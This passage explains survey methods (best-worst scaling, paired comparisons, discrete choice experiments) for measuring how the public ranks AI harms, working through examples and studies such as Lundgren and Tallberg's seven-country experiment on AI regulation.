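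However, the analysis covered only the 316 respondents who reported that their attitudes to AI had not changed. One reason to exclude the others is that someone who lost a job to AI between the surveys might sensibly answer differently, which wouldn't count against the method. But the restriction also removes people whose attitudes drift because they never had firm ones, and their priorities are the most likely to shift between surveys. The official has to serve them too, and would probably find the priorities of the whole public less stable than those of the 316.

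The choice of attributes may also have raised the agreement. An intraclass correlation is high when the items measured differ from each other much more than they change between occasions. Respondents will prefer "AI not causing harm" to "allowing industry to self-regulate" in almost any month, and pairs like that raise the agreement. The official's five harms include no option that people would so clearly rank last. A stable average also doesn't show that individuals are stable, since Ruth could move privacy up her list while Omar moved it down.

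### Choosing between two

A paired comparison is best-worst scaling with a list of two. Picking the more important item also identifies the less important one, and the logit formula reduces to the one for programmes A and B. The five harms make ten pairs. Each question is very easy but reveals the order of only one pair, while picking the most and least important items from a list of four reveals the order of five pairs.

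The best-known use of paired comparisons for AI risk is the Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), an exercise the non-profit ran with OpenAI. Over two weeks in June 2023, 1,000 Americans, chosen to match the population on age, gender, income and region, used a wiki survey, a website where people vote on pairs of statements and can add their own. Every statement completed a sentence beginning "When it comes to making AI safe for the public". The organisers wrote 92 of the 136 statements and participants wrote the other 44, including the top five. OpenAI agreed in advance to consider and respond to the results.

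Each statement's score depended on its wins and losses. The top statement, with a score of 67, was that people should fully understand AI systems and not rely too heavily on things they don't understand. A call for sufficient regulation came second with 66, and a call to scrap regulation and let AI "run wild" came last. When the organisers sorted the statements into 15 categories, oversight, understanding and governance had the highest average scores. Misuse scored highest among the risk categories. The Collective Intelligence Project concluded that people cared more about good governance than about any specific risk.

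That conclusion is hard to apply to a budget, because governance is largely a means of reducing specific risks. A voter who has to choose between sufficient regulation and preventing misinformation may pick regulation because it would reduce misinformation and other harms too. The votes show that Americans wanted AI to be regulated, but not which harm they wanted regulators to tackle first.

The ranking may also have been sensitive to wording. A statement against AI being "used to spread misinformation" came 8th, while one against its being "used for disinformation" came 35th. Some voters may have distinguished honest mistakes from deliberate lies, but that seems unlikely to account for 27 places. The organisers also removed statements they could not act on, such as one that humankind should not be dabbling in AI at all. This made the results more useful to OpenAI, but meant that outright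 opposition to AI could not win, however many people shared it.

### Why people put one risk first

A much larger set of paired comparisons offers some evidence about the reasons behind people's priorities. In *Priorities for Preventive Action*, Friedman asked 3,000 Americans in the summer of 2017 to compare life-threatening risks two at a time. The 100 risks, from heart disease to asteroid collisions, formed 4,950 pairs. This was too many for one person to judge, so each person made 60 choices between randomly chosen risks. Each risk's score was the share of its comparisons in which people chose it.

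Respondents chose between risks on nine dimensions. These included which risk the federal government should spend more money to reduce, which had killed more Americans in the past year, which was more unfair to its victims, which the government had more responsibility for reducing, and which could do more harm in a disastrous year. By asking about these separately, Friedman could examine whether people prioritize a risk because they think it does a lot of harm, which a single importance rating leaves unclear.

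Respondents had a fair idea of what kills people, with a correlation of 0.82 between perceived and actual deaths. But perceived harm alone explained only about a third of the variation in spending priorities. Adding judgements about unfairness to victims and government responsibility raised this to about 83%. Terrorism, for example, ranked 51st for perceived deaths, close to bicycle accidents, but second for both unfairness and government responsibility, and third for spending.

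This pattern held among Democrats and Republicans and at different levels of education. It suggests that the official shouldn't assume that better information about the size of each AI harm would align the public's priorities with the analysts'. People might accept every estimate and still put a smaller harm first because its victims had no say in it. In a follow-up survey, respondents tended to base their judgements of unfairness on whether victims could control their exposure and whether someone had inflicted the harm deliberately. Loss of control of AI would seem very unfair on the first ground, since nobody can opt out of it, but fraud might seem worse on the second.

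Friedman calls these results correlations. People may decide that they want money spent on terrorism and then call terrorism unfair to defend the decision. The study also covered only threats to life, which leaves out most of what is bad about job loss and surveillance. The results were unclear on disaster potential, which matters a great deal for loss of control. Disaster potential did not significantly predict priorities when Friedman compared the 100 risks, but it did in a more detailed analysis of individual choices.

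"Artificial intelligence" was one of the 100 risks. According to the supplement to *Priorities for Preventive Action*, respondents chose it over the alternative in 26% of its comparisons on spending, which placed it 88th, just behind benign tumours. Biological terrorism came 14th and cyberattacks 17th, each chosen in about two-thirds of its comparisons. These 2017 rankings are a poor guide to opinion in 2026, but they show how much a label can matter, because today's analysts would count AI-assisted biological and cyber attacks among the main risks from AI.

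Friedman also asked a question close to the official's own. Some respondents chose which risk should get more money in total, and others chose which should get more of an extra $1 billion. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.95. People may have much the same priorities for extra money as for total money, or they may have overlooked the difference. A few risks ranked very differently, though. Infrastructure collapse was 16th for total spending and 39th for the extra billion, while Alzheimer's disease rose from 9th to 2nd. Friedman didn't tell respondents what the money would achieve, so they had to guess whether a billion dollars would do more against Alzheimer's than against infrastructure collapse.

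Paired comparisons suited a study of this size because they are quick. Half the respondents finished the whole survey in under 13 minutes, and their judgements about deaths were as accurate at the end as at the beginning. Friedman notes, however, that a few random pairs provide little information about any one person. Group averages can also mislead. For example, climate change ranked 38th for spending overall, but 6th among Democrats and 69th among Republicans.

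### Scores depend on the list

A best-worst score describes an item's position among the other items, so it can change when those items change. Suppose the official drops surveillance from the study and shows Ruth the remaining four harms in four lists of three, so that each harm appears three times. Ruth's views are the same as before, but without surveillance to come last, she picks fraud as least important every time. Fraud's score, divided by the number of showings, falls from −0.25 to −1, and job loss falls from 0 to −0.33.

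The logit model handles this better, because it assumes that removing one harm leaves the ratio between the chances of any two others being chosen unchanged. That assumption can fail when harms resemble each other, as deepfakes and fraud do, and overlapping categories are a problem for every method in which items compete. The model also doesn't help with a harm that was never on the list. Von Huben and colleagues invited people to name important issues that their questions had missed, and 31% did. Most of these issues were already among the 24 attributes, but each person had seen only some of the possible lists. Respondents are therefore poorly placed to notice what a researcher has left out, so researchers have to draw up a complete list first.

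### No zero point

Ruth's five scores add up to zero, as every respondent's do, because each "most" comes with a "least". If Priya believes that all five harms are emergencies and Tom believes that all five are hype, but both rank the harms as Ruth does, all three respondents will have identical scores. The official could learn from these scores how to order the five harms, but not whether to spend £100 million, or any money, on them.

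Anchored scaling is a partial remedy. After each list, the researcher adds a question such as "Are all four of these worth extra public money, only some of them, or none?" The statistical model then treats "worth extra money" as one more item in the list, a threshold with its V fixed at zero. Priya's answer of "all" puts every harm in the list above the threshold, Tom's "none" puts every harm below it, and Ruth's "some" puts the threshold between her most and least important harms. A simpler version asks about each harm once, after the lists are finished. In both versions, a positive V means that people tend to consider the harm worth extra money, and the results now distinguish Priya from Tom.

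The anchor brings back some of the problems that best-worst scaling was meant to avoid. People can interpret "worth extra public money" strictly or generously, just as they can "very important", and those who tend to agree with things can answer "all" every time. The new zero also marks a threshold, not the absence of value. If loss of control has a V of 2 and fraud a V of 1, loss of control is twice as far above the threshold but not necessarily worth twice as much money.

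### When "most" and "least" follow different rules

People may use different standards to choose the most and least important items, but the usual model assumes they apply the same standard in opposite directions. For example, a respondent might pick loss of control as most important because it would be the worst outcome, and surveillance as least important because she thinks the courts should deal with it. Subtracting "least important" choices from "most important" choices would then mix judgments about severity with judgments about who is responsible.

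Researchers can check for this by estimating one set of values from the "most" choices and another from the "least" choices. If respondents apply the same standard to both, the second set should be roughly the first with the signs reversed. Von Huben and colleagues tested the effect of changing the assumed order of the two choices, but their model still used a single set of values for both, so the test doesn't settle whether respondents applied the same standard.

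It also helps to report the two counts separately. A harm that a third of people pick as most important and a third pick as least important scores zero, and so does a harm that nobody picks as either. An official would handle these harms very differently, because the public is divided over the first and has no strong view on the second.

A more direct approach is to specify the standard in the question. *Using Best Worst Scaling to Investigate Perceptions of Control & Concern* compared how worrying people in the UK found various risks with how much control they felt they had over them. The official could similarly ask one set of questions about how bad each AI harm would be and another about how much the government should do to prevent it, though this would double the length of the survey.

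### No amounts change hands

The most serious limitation for the official is that the lists give no amounts for the harms. Ruth would give the same best-worst answers whether she thought one job loss was as bad as 20 frauds or as bad as 50, because she sees only the words "fraud" and "job loss". Yet that difference decided how she wanted the next £10 million spent. Mühlbacher and colleagues point out that, in general, best-worst counts cannot yield the rates at which people would exchange one thing for another. In 2008 Louviere and Islam compared such importance scores with results from methods that do include amounts.

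The official could add amounts to the list, so that Ruth chooses between "40,000 fewer frauds a year" and "1,000 fewer job losses a year". Her answer would show which improvement she would rather have for £10 million. But it would apply only to those figures. If analysts cut their estimate of frauds prevented from 40,000 to 30,000, her choice might change, and the official would have to ask again.

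Finding Ruth's exchange rate requires varying the amounts from question to question. One form of best-worst scaling, the profile case, does this. Each question describes a single programme, with a stated level for each harm, and asks for the programme's best and worst features. Ruth might say the best feature is that it cuts frauds to 60,000 a year, and the worst is that it allows 6,000 job losses. She still doesn't have to decide whether she would accept those job losses to get the reduction in fraud.

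## Discrete choice experiments: how choices become exchange rates

A discrete choice experiment makes Ruth decide that by asking her to choose between complete programmes. To get less of one harm, she usually has to accept more of another or pay more. *Learning Preferences from Conjoint Data* (Acharya, Hainmueller and Xu, 2026) notes that marketing researchers have used such experiments for decades. Political scientists took them up widely after 2014.

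### Attributes, levels and choice sets

The researcher first chooses the attributes, which are the features that differ between programmes, and the levels that each attribute can take. Suppose the official starts with two harms and a cost:

| Attribute | Levels in the new programmes | Current policy |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs lost to AI each year | 60,000, 80,000, 100,000 or 120,000 | 120,000 |
| Chance of a major AI-assisted attack each year | 2%, 3%, 4% or 5% | 5% |
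| Extra cost to each household each year | £15, £30, £45 or £60 | £0 |

A short list is easier to answer but leaves things out. In *Valuing health and wellbeing using discrete choice experiment*, Wang, Rowen and colleagues (2025) cut a questionnaire from 25 aspects of health and wellbeing to 13, partly because 25 would have been too demanding for respondents. They then discussed the wording with 11 members of the public and ran a pilot with 100.

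The wording needs this care because respondents may not share the researcher's vocabulary. *Determinants of Citizen Acceptability of Predictive Tools in Children's Social Care* (Bogiatzis-Gibbons, 2025) describes a planned experiment on software that helps social workers decide which children may be at risk. The plan uses "data-based tool" instead of "AI system", a term that people in an earlier survey had understood in different ways. It also gives respondents a baseline for judging improvements: without the software, social workers miss 10 at-risk children in every 100 referred to them.

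Three attributes with four levels each make 64 possible programmes and 2,016 possible pairs, far too many for one person to compare. The researcher selects some pairs and divides them among respondents. Wang and colleagues spread 600 pairs over 50 blocks, and each person answered one block of 13 questions. The attributes have to vary independently across the selected pairs. If every programme that reduced attacks also cost more, the researcher couldn't tell whether people who rejected those programmes disliked the cost or didn't care about attacks.

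One of Ruth's questions might look like this:

| | Programme A | Programme B | Current policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs lost each year | 100,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Chance of an attack each year | 3% | 4% | 5% |
| Cost to each household each year | £15 | £30 | £0 |

The last column lets Ruth turn down both programmes. Without it, someone who wanted neither would still have to pick one, and the official might mistake that choice for support. Bogiatzis-Gibbons's plan has no such option, so it can show which tool people prefer but not whether they want social workers to use either. The drawback of offering this option is that people who choose current policy reveal less about how they compare A with B. Some choose it every time, perhaps because they distrust the government or refuse to trade one harm for another, and the researcher has to ask a follow-up question to find out why.

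### From choices to an exchange rate

The researcher then fits a logit model, which means finding the coefficients that make the observed choices most probable. Suppose the result is:

V = −0.01 × (thousands of jobs lost) − 0.5 × (chance of an attack, in percentage points) − 0.02 × (household cost, in pounds)

Programme A has a V of −1 − 1.5 − 0.3, or −2.8. Programme B has a V of −3.2 and current policy −3.7. With the logit formula for three options, about 48% of people would choose A, 32% B and 20% current policy. (Researchers often add a constant for current policy, because some people favour it whatever the numbers say. Here the constant is zero.)

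An exchange rate is a pair of changes that leaves V where it was. Cutting the chance of an attack by one percentage point raises V by 0.5, and each extra thousand job losses lowers it by 0.01. The number of job losses that would cancel out the cut is therefore

0.5 / 0.01 = 50 thousand

and the household cost that would cancel it out is

0.5 / 0.02 = £25 a year

So a one-point cut in the yearly chance of an attack is worth 50,000 jobs, or £25 a year per household. Economists call the first ratio a marginal rate of substitution and the second willingness to pay.

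If respondents were more attentive, all three coefficients would be larger, but the ratio would stay the same, as with Ruth's rescaled scores. The ratio also doesn't depend on how popular a programme already is. A small improvement wins over more people when opinion is evenly split than when 95% already favour the programme, but *Embedding Foundation Model Predictions in Discrete-Choice Models with Structural Guarantees* (2026) shows that the influence of popularity cancels out when one attribute's effect is divided by another's.

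The example assumes that every percentage point matters equally. But for health, Wang and colleagues found that people minded a move from the third to the fourth level of severity, or from the fourth to the fifth, more than the milder steps. Researchers can test this assumption by estimating a separate value for each level. If the step from 5% to 4% turned out to be worth twice the step from 3% to 2%, the official would need two exchange rates.

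### Groups with different priorities

A rate of 50,000 jobs may not match any individual's preferences. Suppose half the public has coefficients of −0.9 for attacks and −0.005 for jobs, while the other half has −0.1 and −0.015. The averages are −0.5 and −0.01, as before. But the first half would accept 180,000 job losses for a one-point cut in the chance of an attack, and the second half fewer than 7,000. The first figure is an extrapolation, since the survey's levels span only 60,000 jobs. If everyone has the same cost coefficient, the first half would pay £45 a year for the cut and the second half £5.

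The average of the two groups' rates is about 93,000, well above the rate of 50,000. Acharya and colleagues point out that a ratio of averages generally differs from an average of ratios, so researchers have to estimate the coefficients for each person or group before dividing them.

Researchers can look for such groups with a latent class model. They choose the number of groups, partly by judgement, and the model estimates coefficients for each group and the probability that each respondent belongs to it. *Estimating Heterogeneous Causal Effects of High-Dimensional Treatments* (2022) applied a similar method to an experiment on immigration and reported results with two groups and with three. In each version, one group was significantly less willing to accept immigrants from Iraq.

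A mixed logit model assumes instead that coefficients vary smoothly across the population, often following a bell curve, and estimates the curve's centre and spread. It can also estimate whether people who care more about one attribute tend to care more about another. Bogiatzis-Gibbons expected some people to care mainly about the software's accuracy and others about rights or equal treatment.

The shape of the curve can affect the results. A bell curve always extends past zero, which implies that a few people want more job losses. Bogiatzis-Gibbons planned to compare the bell curve for accuracy with one that stays on one side of zero, since presumably everyone wants accurate software. Willingness to pay is especially sensitive to the shape, because anyone whose cost coefficient is close to zero appears willing to pay an enormous sum.

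### Marginal means and component effects

Political scientists usually report simpler summaries, such as marginal means. The marginal mean of a level is the average probability that people choose a programme with that level, whatever its other features. If the official dropped the current-policy option and paired programmes at random, the coefficients above would imply marginal means of about 66% for programmes with a 2% chance of attack and about 34% for programmes with a 5% chance.

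*Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, 2014) introduced the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which is the change in that probability when one attribute moves from a baseline level to another. Here, the AMCE of raising the chance of an attack from 2% to 5% is −32 percentage points. The AMCE of raising job losses from 60,000 to 120,000 is −12 points, because the probability falls from 56% to 44%.

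Both summaries are popular because researchers can calculate them from a randomised experiment without assuming a formula for utility. Lundgren and Tallberg mainly reported marginal means for the 256,302 regulatory proposals that their respondents evaluated. Marginal means show the level of support directly. They also make groups easier to compare, since an AMCE can differ between Danes and Slovaks just because they disagree about the baseline.

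The 32 points are the effect of three extra percentage points of risk, and the 12 points are the effect of 60,000 more job losses, so the official can't conclude that attacks matter nearly three times as much as jobs. To get an exchange rate, the official could divide each effect by the size of the change and compare the results. This gives about 53,000 jobs per percentage point, close to the correct 50,000, but it works only because everyone in the example has the same values. If the public were split into the two halves described above, the rate would again describe neither half.

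Scores for an attribute's "importance" are even easier to misread, because they are swing weights for the ranges that the researcher chose. A common method takes the difference in V between an attribute's best and worst levels and divides it by the total for all attributes. The differences are 1.5 for attacks, 0.6 for jobs and 0.9 for cost, so attacks get 50% of the importance, jobs 20% and cost 30%. If the survey had included job losses of up to 260,000, the difference for jobs would have been 2.0. Jobs would then have come first with 45%, and attacks would have fallen to 34%, even though nobody's values would have changed and a one-point cut would still be worth 50,000 jobs.

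They can also depend on which other attributes are listed. Anxiety ranked among the five most important attributes for some of Wang and colleagues' British respondents, but it had ranked last in other studies, which used only nine of the 13 attributes.

### When the average and the majority disagree

*What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* (Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik, 2022) raises a more basic objection. A feature can have a positive AMCE even when most people prefer the alternative, yet political scientists often read a positive AMCE as a sign of majority support.

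Suppose programmes differ in whether they lead to low, medium or high job losses and in whether they allow or ban AI surveillance of public places. Ruth and Priya always choose the programme with fewer job losses. If two programmes are equal on jobs, they mildly prefer the one that allows surveillance, because it might catch criminals. Omar always chooses a ban, and considers jobs only when both programmes have the same surveillance policy. There are six possible programmes. If each one faces the other five, the results are:

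| Person | Wins for programmes that allow surveillance | Wins for programmes that ban it |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 9 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Priya | 9 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Omar | 3 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Total | 21 of 45 (47%) | 24 of 45 (53%) |

Banning surveillance has an AMCE of about +7 points, even though two of the three people, Ruth and Priya, would rather allow it. Their preference is weak and affects their choices only when job losses are equal. Omar wants a ban so strongly that he always chooses a programme that bans surveillance over one that allows it.

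Bansak, Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto replied that the AMCE instead measures a feature's average effect on vote share. Candidates and programmes nearly always differ in several ways at once, so how strongly people feel about a feature affects how many votes it wins or loses. Imai (2020) wrote in *Conjoint Controversy* that the two sides agreed about what the AMCE is and disagreed only about whether it is useful for studying elections. For the official, its usefulness depends on the decision. If surveillance is one part of a package, the AMCE helps predict how much support the package will gain or lose. In a referendum on surveillance alone, Ruth and Priya outvote Omar, however strongly each of them feels.

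Acharya and colleagues found a similar pattern in a real experiment in which 1,191 people chose between political candidates. The candidate's gender had almost no effect on average, but their model estimated that 83% of respondents preferred women. Most of them had only a weak preference, and gender accounted for only about 3% of what drove their choices. The 83% is less certain than it looks, because the model predicts each person's preferences from traits such as age and party, and statisticians have no established way to calculate a margin of error for such a share.

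### Ignored attributes

Researchers who calculate exchange rates assume that people weigh all the attributes, but many people don't. Jiang, Street and colleagues (2025), in *How do Design Characteristics Affect Respondent Engagement?*, asked Australians to make 21 choices, each between two health states described by five attributes. When all five attributes differed, the researchers estimated that only 22% to 28% of people considered all five. In Wang and colleagues' study, about 27% said they had considered all the information every time.

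Ignoring the cost is a particular problem. In *Mode and Frame Matter*, about 11% of respondents in an internet panel reported doing so, compared with 24% in another group. If a quarter of the official's respondents ignored the cost and the rest had a cost coefficient of −0.02, the average would be −0.015, and a one-point cut in the chance of an attack would seem to be worth £33 a year instead of £25. A small group that considers only the cost can distort the results in the other direction. *Gender, caste, and heterogeneous farmer preferences for wheat varietal traits*, a study in rural India, found that 5% of farmers had done this, and that leaving them out substantially changed the estimated willingness to pay for every trait.

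The obvious remedy is to simplify the questions. When Jiang and colleagues made two of the five attributes identical in each pair, the share of respondents who considered every attribute rose to between 28% and 54%, depending on how they selected the pairs, but the estimated share who ignored every attribute also rose in three of the four designs. Reminders are less dependable. *Would a simple attention-reminder in discrete choice experiments affect heuristics* found that the share paying full attention rose from 6% to 18% after a reminder under one statistical model, but stayed below 1% under another.

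These percentages are uncertain. Arora, Quaife and colleagues (2022) warn in *Discrete choice analysis of health worker job preferences in Ethiopia* that the usual models can misclassify someone who cares little about an attribute as having ignored it, which overstates the problem. The difference matters to the official because Ruth's answers are accurate if £60 a year makes no difference to her, but if she skipped the cost to save time, they don't show what she would pay.

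### Implausible programmes

Mixing levels at random can produce programmes that nobody would propose. One of the official's 64 programmes costs £60 per household and leaves job losses and the chance of an attack the same as under current policy. Respondents may stop taking the survey seriously, or assume such an expensive programme must have benefits the table left out.

Implausible programmes also affect the AMCE, which averages over all the combinations in the experiment. Imai therefore warns against making every combination equally likely without a good reason. Bogiatzis-Gibbons planned to do this, on the grounds that no realistic data existed on which features such software would combine. The official could remove the worst combinations, but removing too many would make the attributes vary together, so the researcher could no longer separate their effects.

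### Fatigue and careless answers

Long surveys tire people, though perhaps less than expected. In *Beyond the breaking point?*, Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2019) found that the burden on respondents did not increase much as researchers added attributes. But carelessness is common even in ordinary surveys. Bogiatzis-Gibbons cites work by Clayton and colleagues showing that only about 80% of people make the same choice when they see the same question twice. If everyone is equally error-prone, people pick the option they don't want about 11% of the time.

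Such errors pull every marginal mean towards 50%. They distort exchange rates less if they shrink all the coefficients by a similar proportion, but the shrinkage may be uneven because some comparisons are harder than others. Bogiatzis-Gibbons planned to measure the errors by repeating the first question at the end with the two options swapped, which also identifies people who always choose the option on the left.

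A dominance check is a question in which one programme is better in every way. Wang and colleagues put one in each block. The official could ask people to choose between a programme with 60,000 job losses, a 2% chance of attack and a cost of £15, and one with 120,000 job losses, a 5% chance of attack and a cost of £60. The coefficients in the example imply that about 95% of people would choose the better programme. The check misses half of those who answer at random. It also misses anyone who looks only at the cost, because the better programme is cheaper.

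### Small chances

The example uses chances of 2% to 5% because people can picture them. Many of the risks that worry analysts are much less likely, and respondents may treat both 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 as "almost never". Others notice only the proportion by which a risk falls. At the example's exchange rate, a cut from 4% to 2% is worth 100,000 jobs. If people also value a cut from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000 at 100,000 jobs, because both cuts halve the risk, the exchange rate rises from 50,000 jobs per percentage point to 10 million.

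Pictures can help. An icon array shows a chance as shaded figures in a grid, so a cut from 20 in 1,000 to 18 in 1,000 appears as two fewer shaded figures. But a chance of 1 in 100,000 would need 100,000 figures, too many to display legibly on a phone. A risk ladder can cover a wider range. It places the AI risk among more familiar ones, such as dying in a road accident, and each rung may be ten times as likely as the one below. But people may judge by the number of rungs and treat a tenfold difference as a small step. The familiar risks also have their own associations. Drivers, for example, feel some control over accidents but may feel none over AI.

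These displays help people see that one chance is larger than another, but people still may not value a reduction in risk in proportion to its size. Researchers can test this by offering reductions of several sizes. If people would give up as many jobs for a cut of 1 in 1,000 as for a cut of 10 in 1,000, they are responding to the idea of less risk and not to the amount.

### Why extinction is hard to include

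Suppose the official adds a fourth attribute, the chance that AI causes human extinction this century. Some respondents will always choose the programme with the lowest chance, whatever happens to jobs or costs. The official can't learn from their choices how they would trade jobs against attacks. The model also can't measure how much they value a lower chance of extinction, because any sufficiently large coefficient fits their choices equally well.

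Other respondents won't believe the number. Someone who considers extinction science fiction may ignore the attribute, which looks the same in the data as not caring about human survival. Voters who think AI is likely to drive humanity extinct might dismiss a stated chance of 1 in 1,000 as far too low. If the sample contains both sceptics and people who always choose the lowest chance of extinction, the average coefficient could look reasonable while describing neither group.

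Extinction also violates the model's assumption that the values of the attributes add up. Saving 50,000 jobs has value only if humanity survives, so the value of one attribute depends on another. Acharya and colleagues note that researchers can add terms for such interactions, but that a rule like "always minimise the chance of extinction" doesn't fit this kind of model.

The official could give both programmes the same chance of extinction in some questions, so that even the most worried respondents have to weigh jobs against attacks. The official could also ask respondents at the end whether they believed the numbers. Another option is to replace extinction with a smaller loss of control, such as an AI system that shuts down the electricity grid for a week. People could weigh that against job losses more easily, but the official couldn't simply multiply the result to find what people would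 give up to prevent extinction.

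## What choice experiments on AI have found

In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg asked people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States to choose between proposals for regulating AI. The proposals differed in three ways:

- The purpose was to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI".
- Either government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules.
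- The rules would apply at either the national or the international level.

Each person compared nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. They chose the proposal they preferred in each pair, then rated both from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). Before each set of three pairs, they read a short passage on the benefits and risks of AI in that area, partly so that "innovation" would not seem vaguer than "safety".

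### Safety against innovation in seven countries

People chose proposals meant to strengthen safety about 12 percentage points more often than proposals meant to strengthen innovation. They also preferred government to technology firms and international to national rules, but only by about 3 points each. These averages include the roughly 43% of pairs in which both proposals had the same purpose, so purpose couldn't affect the choice. For the remaining pairs, the 12-point average gap means that people chose safety over innovation about 61% of the time.

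The ratings differed much less. A safety purpose raised a proposal's rating by only about 0.2 points. The least popular combination (innovation, technology firms, national rules) still averaged about 4.5, above the scale's midpoint of 4, and the most popular (safety, government, international rules) averaged about 4.8. An official with only the ratings would learn that people mildly support almost any regulation of AI.

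The results differed a great deal between countries. This table shows how much each feature changed the chance that people chose a proposal, in percentage points. An asterisk marks effects that are not statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over technology firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
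| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4* |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0* | 7.0 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| India | 3.0* | 1.6* | 5.4 |
| China | 1.3* | 10.5 | −4.0 |

Lundgren and Tallberg write that people in all seven countries put safety first, but the evidence for China and India is weak. The effects in those two countries are not statistically significant in the main analysis, which gives extra weight to underrepresented groups. In India, where only 5% of respondents had little education, some people counted about 17 times as much as the average respondent, which makes the estimates less precise. Both effects are significant if every respondent counts equally.

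Careless answers don't seem to explain the Chinese result. People who clicked at random would have shown no preference on any feature, but Chinese respondents preferred government to technology firms more strongly than respondents in any other country. They also gave the highest average support for regulating AI, 5.6 out of 7. They apparently wanted the government to regulate AI but cared little whether the aim was safety or innovation. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India may put more weight on growth driven by technology.

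About 39% of respondents in the survey as a whole failed an attention check that told them, partway through a question about news sources, to tick only "Radio" and "TikTok". The results hardly changed when the researchers dropped these respondents. People also chose the first proposal in a pair 56% of the time, but this doesn't favour either purpose because the researchers assigned features to the two positions at random.

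Political ideology made little difference to people's choices, but those who saw AI as a risk preferred safety more strongly. So did people outside the elite, which Lundgren and Tallberg define as people with a high level of education, a high income and a professional or managerial job. The effect of a safety purpose was 8.5 points smaller in the elite than among people with none of these advantages. The official's colleagues probably belong to this elite, so their instincts may be a poor guide to what the public wants.

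### Labels without amounts

None of the proposals specified how much harm it would prevent or how much innovation it would hold back, so respondents had to guess, and people with identical values could guess differently. Suppose Ruth and Omar would each accept a one-year delay in new AI-designed medicines only if it prevented at least 10,000 frauds. Both assume the safety proposal would cause such a delay, but Ruth assumes it would prevent 50,000 frauds and Omar assumes 5,000. Ruth therefore chooses the safety proposal and Omar chooses innovation. The experiment would record them as disagreeing, even though they have the same exchange rate.

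The official therefore can't infer from the 12-point gap how much innovation people would give up for a given amount of safety. The gap also doesn't show that safety matters four times as much to people as who makes the rules, because the size of each effect depends on the levels the researchers chose to compare. Respondents might also have doubted that they had to choose, since a law can promote both safety and innovation.

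The word "safety" also stood for different harms in different parts of the survey. The introduction to the workplace questions mentioned AI replacing jobs, the one on policing mentioned bias and privacy violations, and the one on warfare mentioned arms races and human responsibility for attacks. Yet the effect of a safety purpose was nearly the same in all three areas, at 12.1 points for the workplace, 11.8 for policing and 13.7 for warfare. People may care about these harms to a similar degree, or they may have responded to the word "safety" without thinking much about what it covered. Even a large difference between the three figures would not have shown which harm people cared about most. Each figure compares safety with innovation in the same area, so it could be high because people fear the harm or because they see little benefit in innovating there.

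Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that American policy, which relies on self-regulation by technology firms, is out of line with public opinion, including in the United States. Their results support the view that Americans want policy to move away from self-regulation, but don't show how far it could move before Americans thought the harm to innovation was too great.

### Principles for AI systems

Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, studied the features people want in AI products by asking 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia about 11 ethical principles that recur in guidelines for AI. Each person imagined using AI in one of three situations (medical treatment, a loan application or education), then made 11 choices between pairs of AI systems, with each system described by four of the principles. A system with "privacy", for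 instance, protected users' data and treated their privacy rights as a core design principle.

Privacy was the most popular principle on average, followed by fairness and transparency. Sustainability and solidarity came last. But these average preferences were weak. The researchers' coefficients imply that only about 56% of people would choose a system that offered privacy over an otherwise equal one that offered solidarity.

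The average conceals large differences. With a latent class model, Carroll and colleagues sorted respondents into four groups. Converted into probabilities, the coefficients for two of the principles look like this:

| Group | Share of respondents | Chance of choosing privacy over solidarity | Chance of choosing avoidance of harm over solidarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethically disengaged | 47% | 50% | 50% |
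| Balanced moderates | 32% | 56% | 54% |
| Privacy-centric | 13% | 83% | 53% |
| Safety-conscious | 8% | 66% | 89% |

The largest group showed a clear preference for only one principle, responsibility, defined as developers accepting legal liability for malfunctions and supporting whistle-blowers. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these people may trust institutions to oversee AI and see no need to think about the details. They may instead have picked at random, or valued all the principles highly and about equally. The same two explanations could apply to the group in von Huben and colleagues' study that had similar scores for every attribute.

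Preferences also depended on the situation. For loan applications, fairness overtook privacy as the most popular principle, and for medical treatment, people gave much more weight to avoiding harm. Even within a single group, the official couldn't safely apply the weights from one use of AI to another.

The principles also don't correspond to the official's five harms. "Avoiding harm" included safety as a design priority, no harm even by accident, and protection against misuse, so it covered loss of control, attacks and fraud together. "Solidarity" combined workers' rights with social cohesion and a social safety net, so its last place doesn't mean people cared least about losing their jobs.

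An earlier German survey also found that people gave principles for AI nearly equal weight on average, but that groups of them had different priorities. For *Artificial intelligence ethics by design*, Kieslich, Keller and Starke asked people in March 2021 about AI systems that help the tax authorities detect fraud. The 1,099 people in their analysis each saw eight cards, one at a time. Each card described a system and used green ticks and red crosses to show which of seven principles it met. People rated each system from 1 to 7, so they never had to choose between systems.

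Kieslich and colleagues measured importance as each principle's share of the total effect on the ratings. Accountability had the largest share, at about 19%, followed by fairness, security, privacy and accuracy at about 15% each, explainability at 13% and machine autonomy at 7%. Machine autonomy meant the system identified suspicious cases without human supervision. The researchers included it because some people might expect a machine to be less biased than a tax inspector.

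They then sorted respondents into five groups:

- 31% valued all the principles highly.
- 24% were largely indifferent to them.
- 15% cared mostly about privacy, security and accountability.
- 15% cared mostly about fairness, accuracy and accountability.
- 14% cared mainly about keeping a human in control.

One card described a system that met all seven principles, including machine autonomy. People who valued all the principles gave it an average of 6.3 out of 7. Those who wanted a human in control, one respondent in seven, gave it 2.8, their lowest rating for any of the eight cards. The average across all respondents slightly favoured machine autonomy, so a designer who followed it would have built the system this group liked least.

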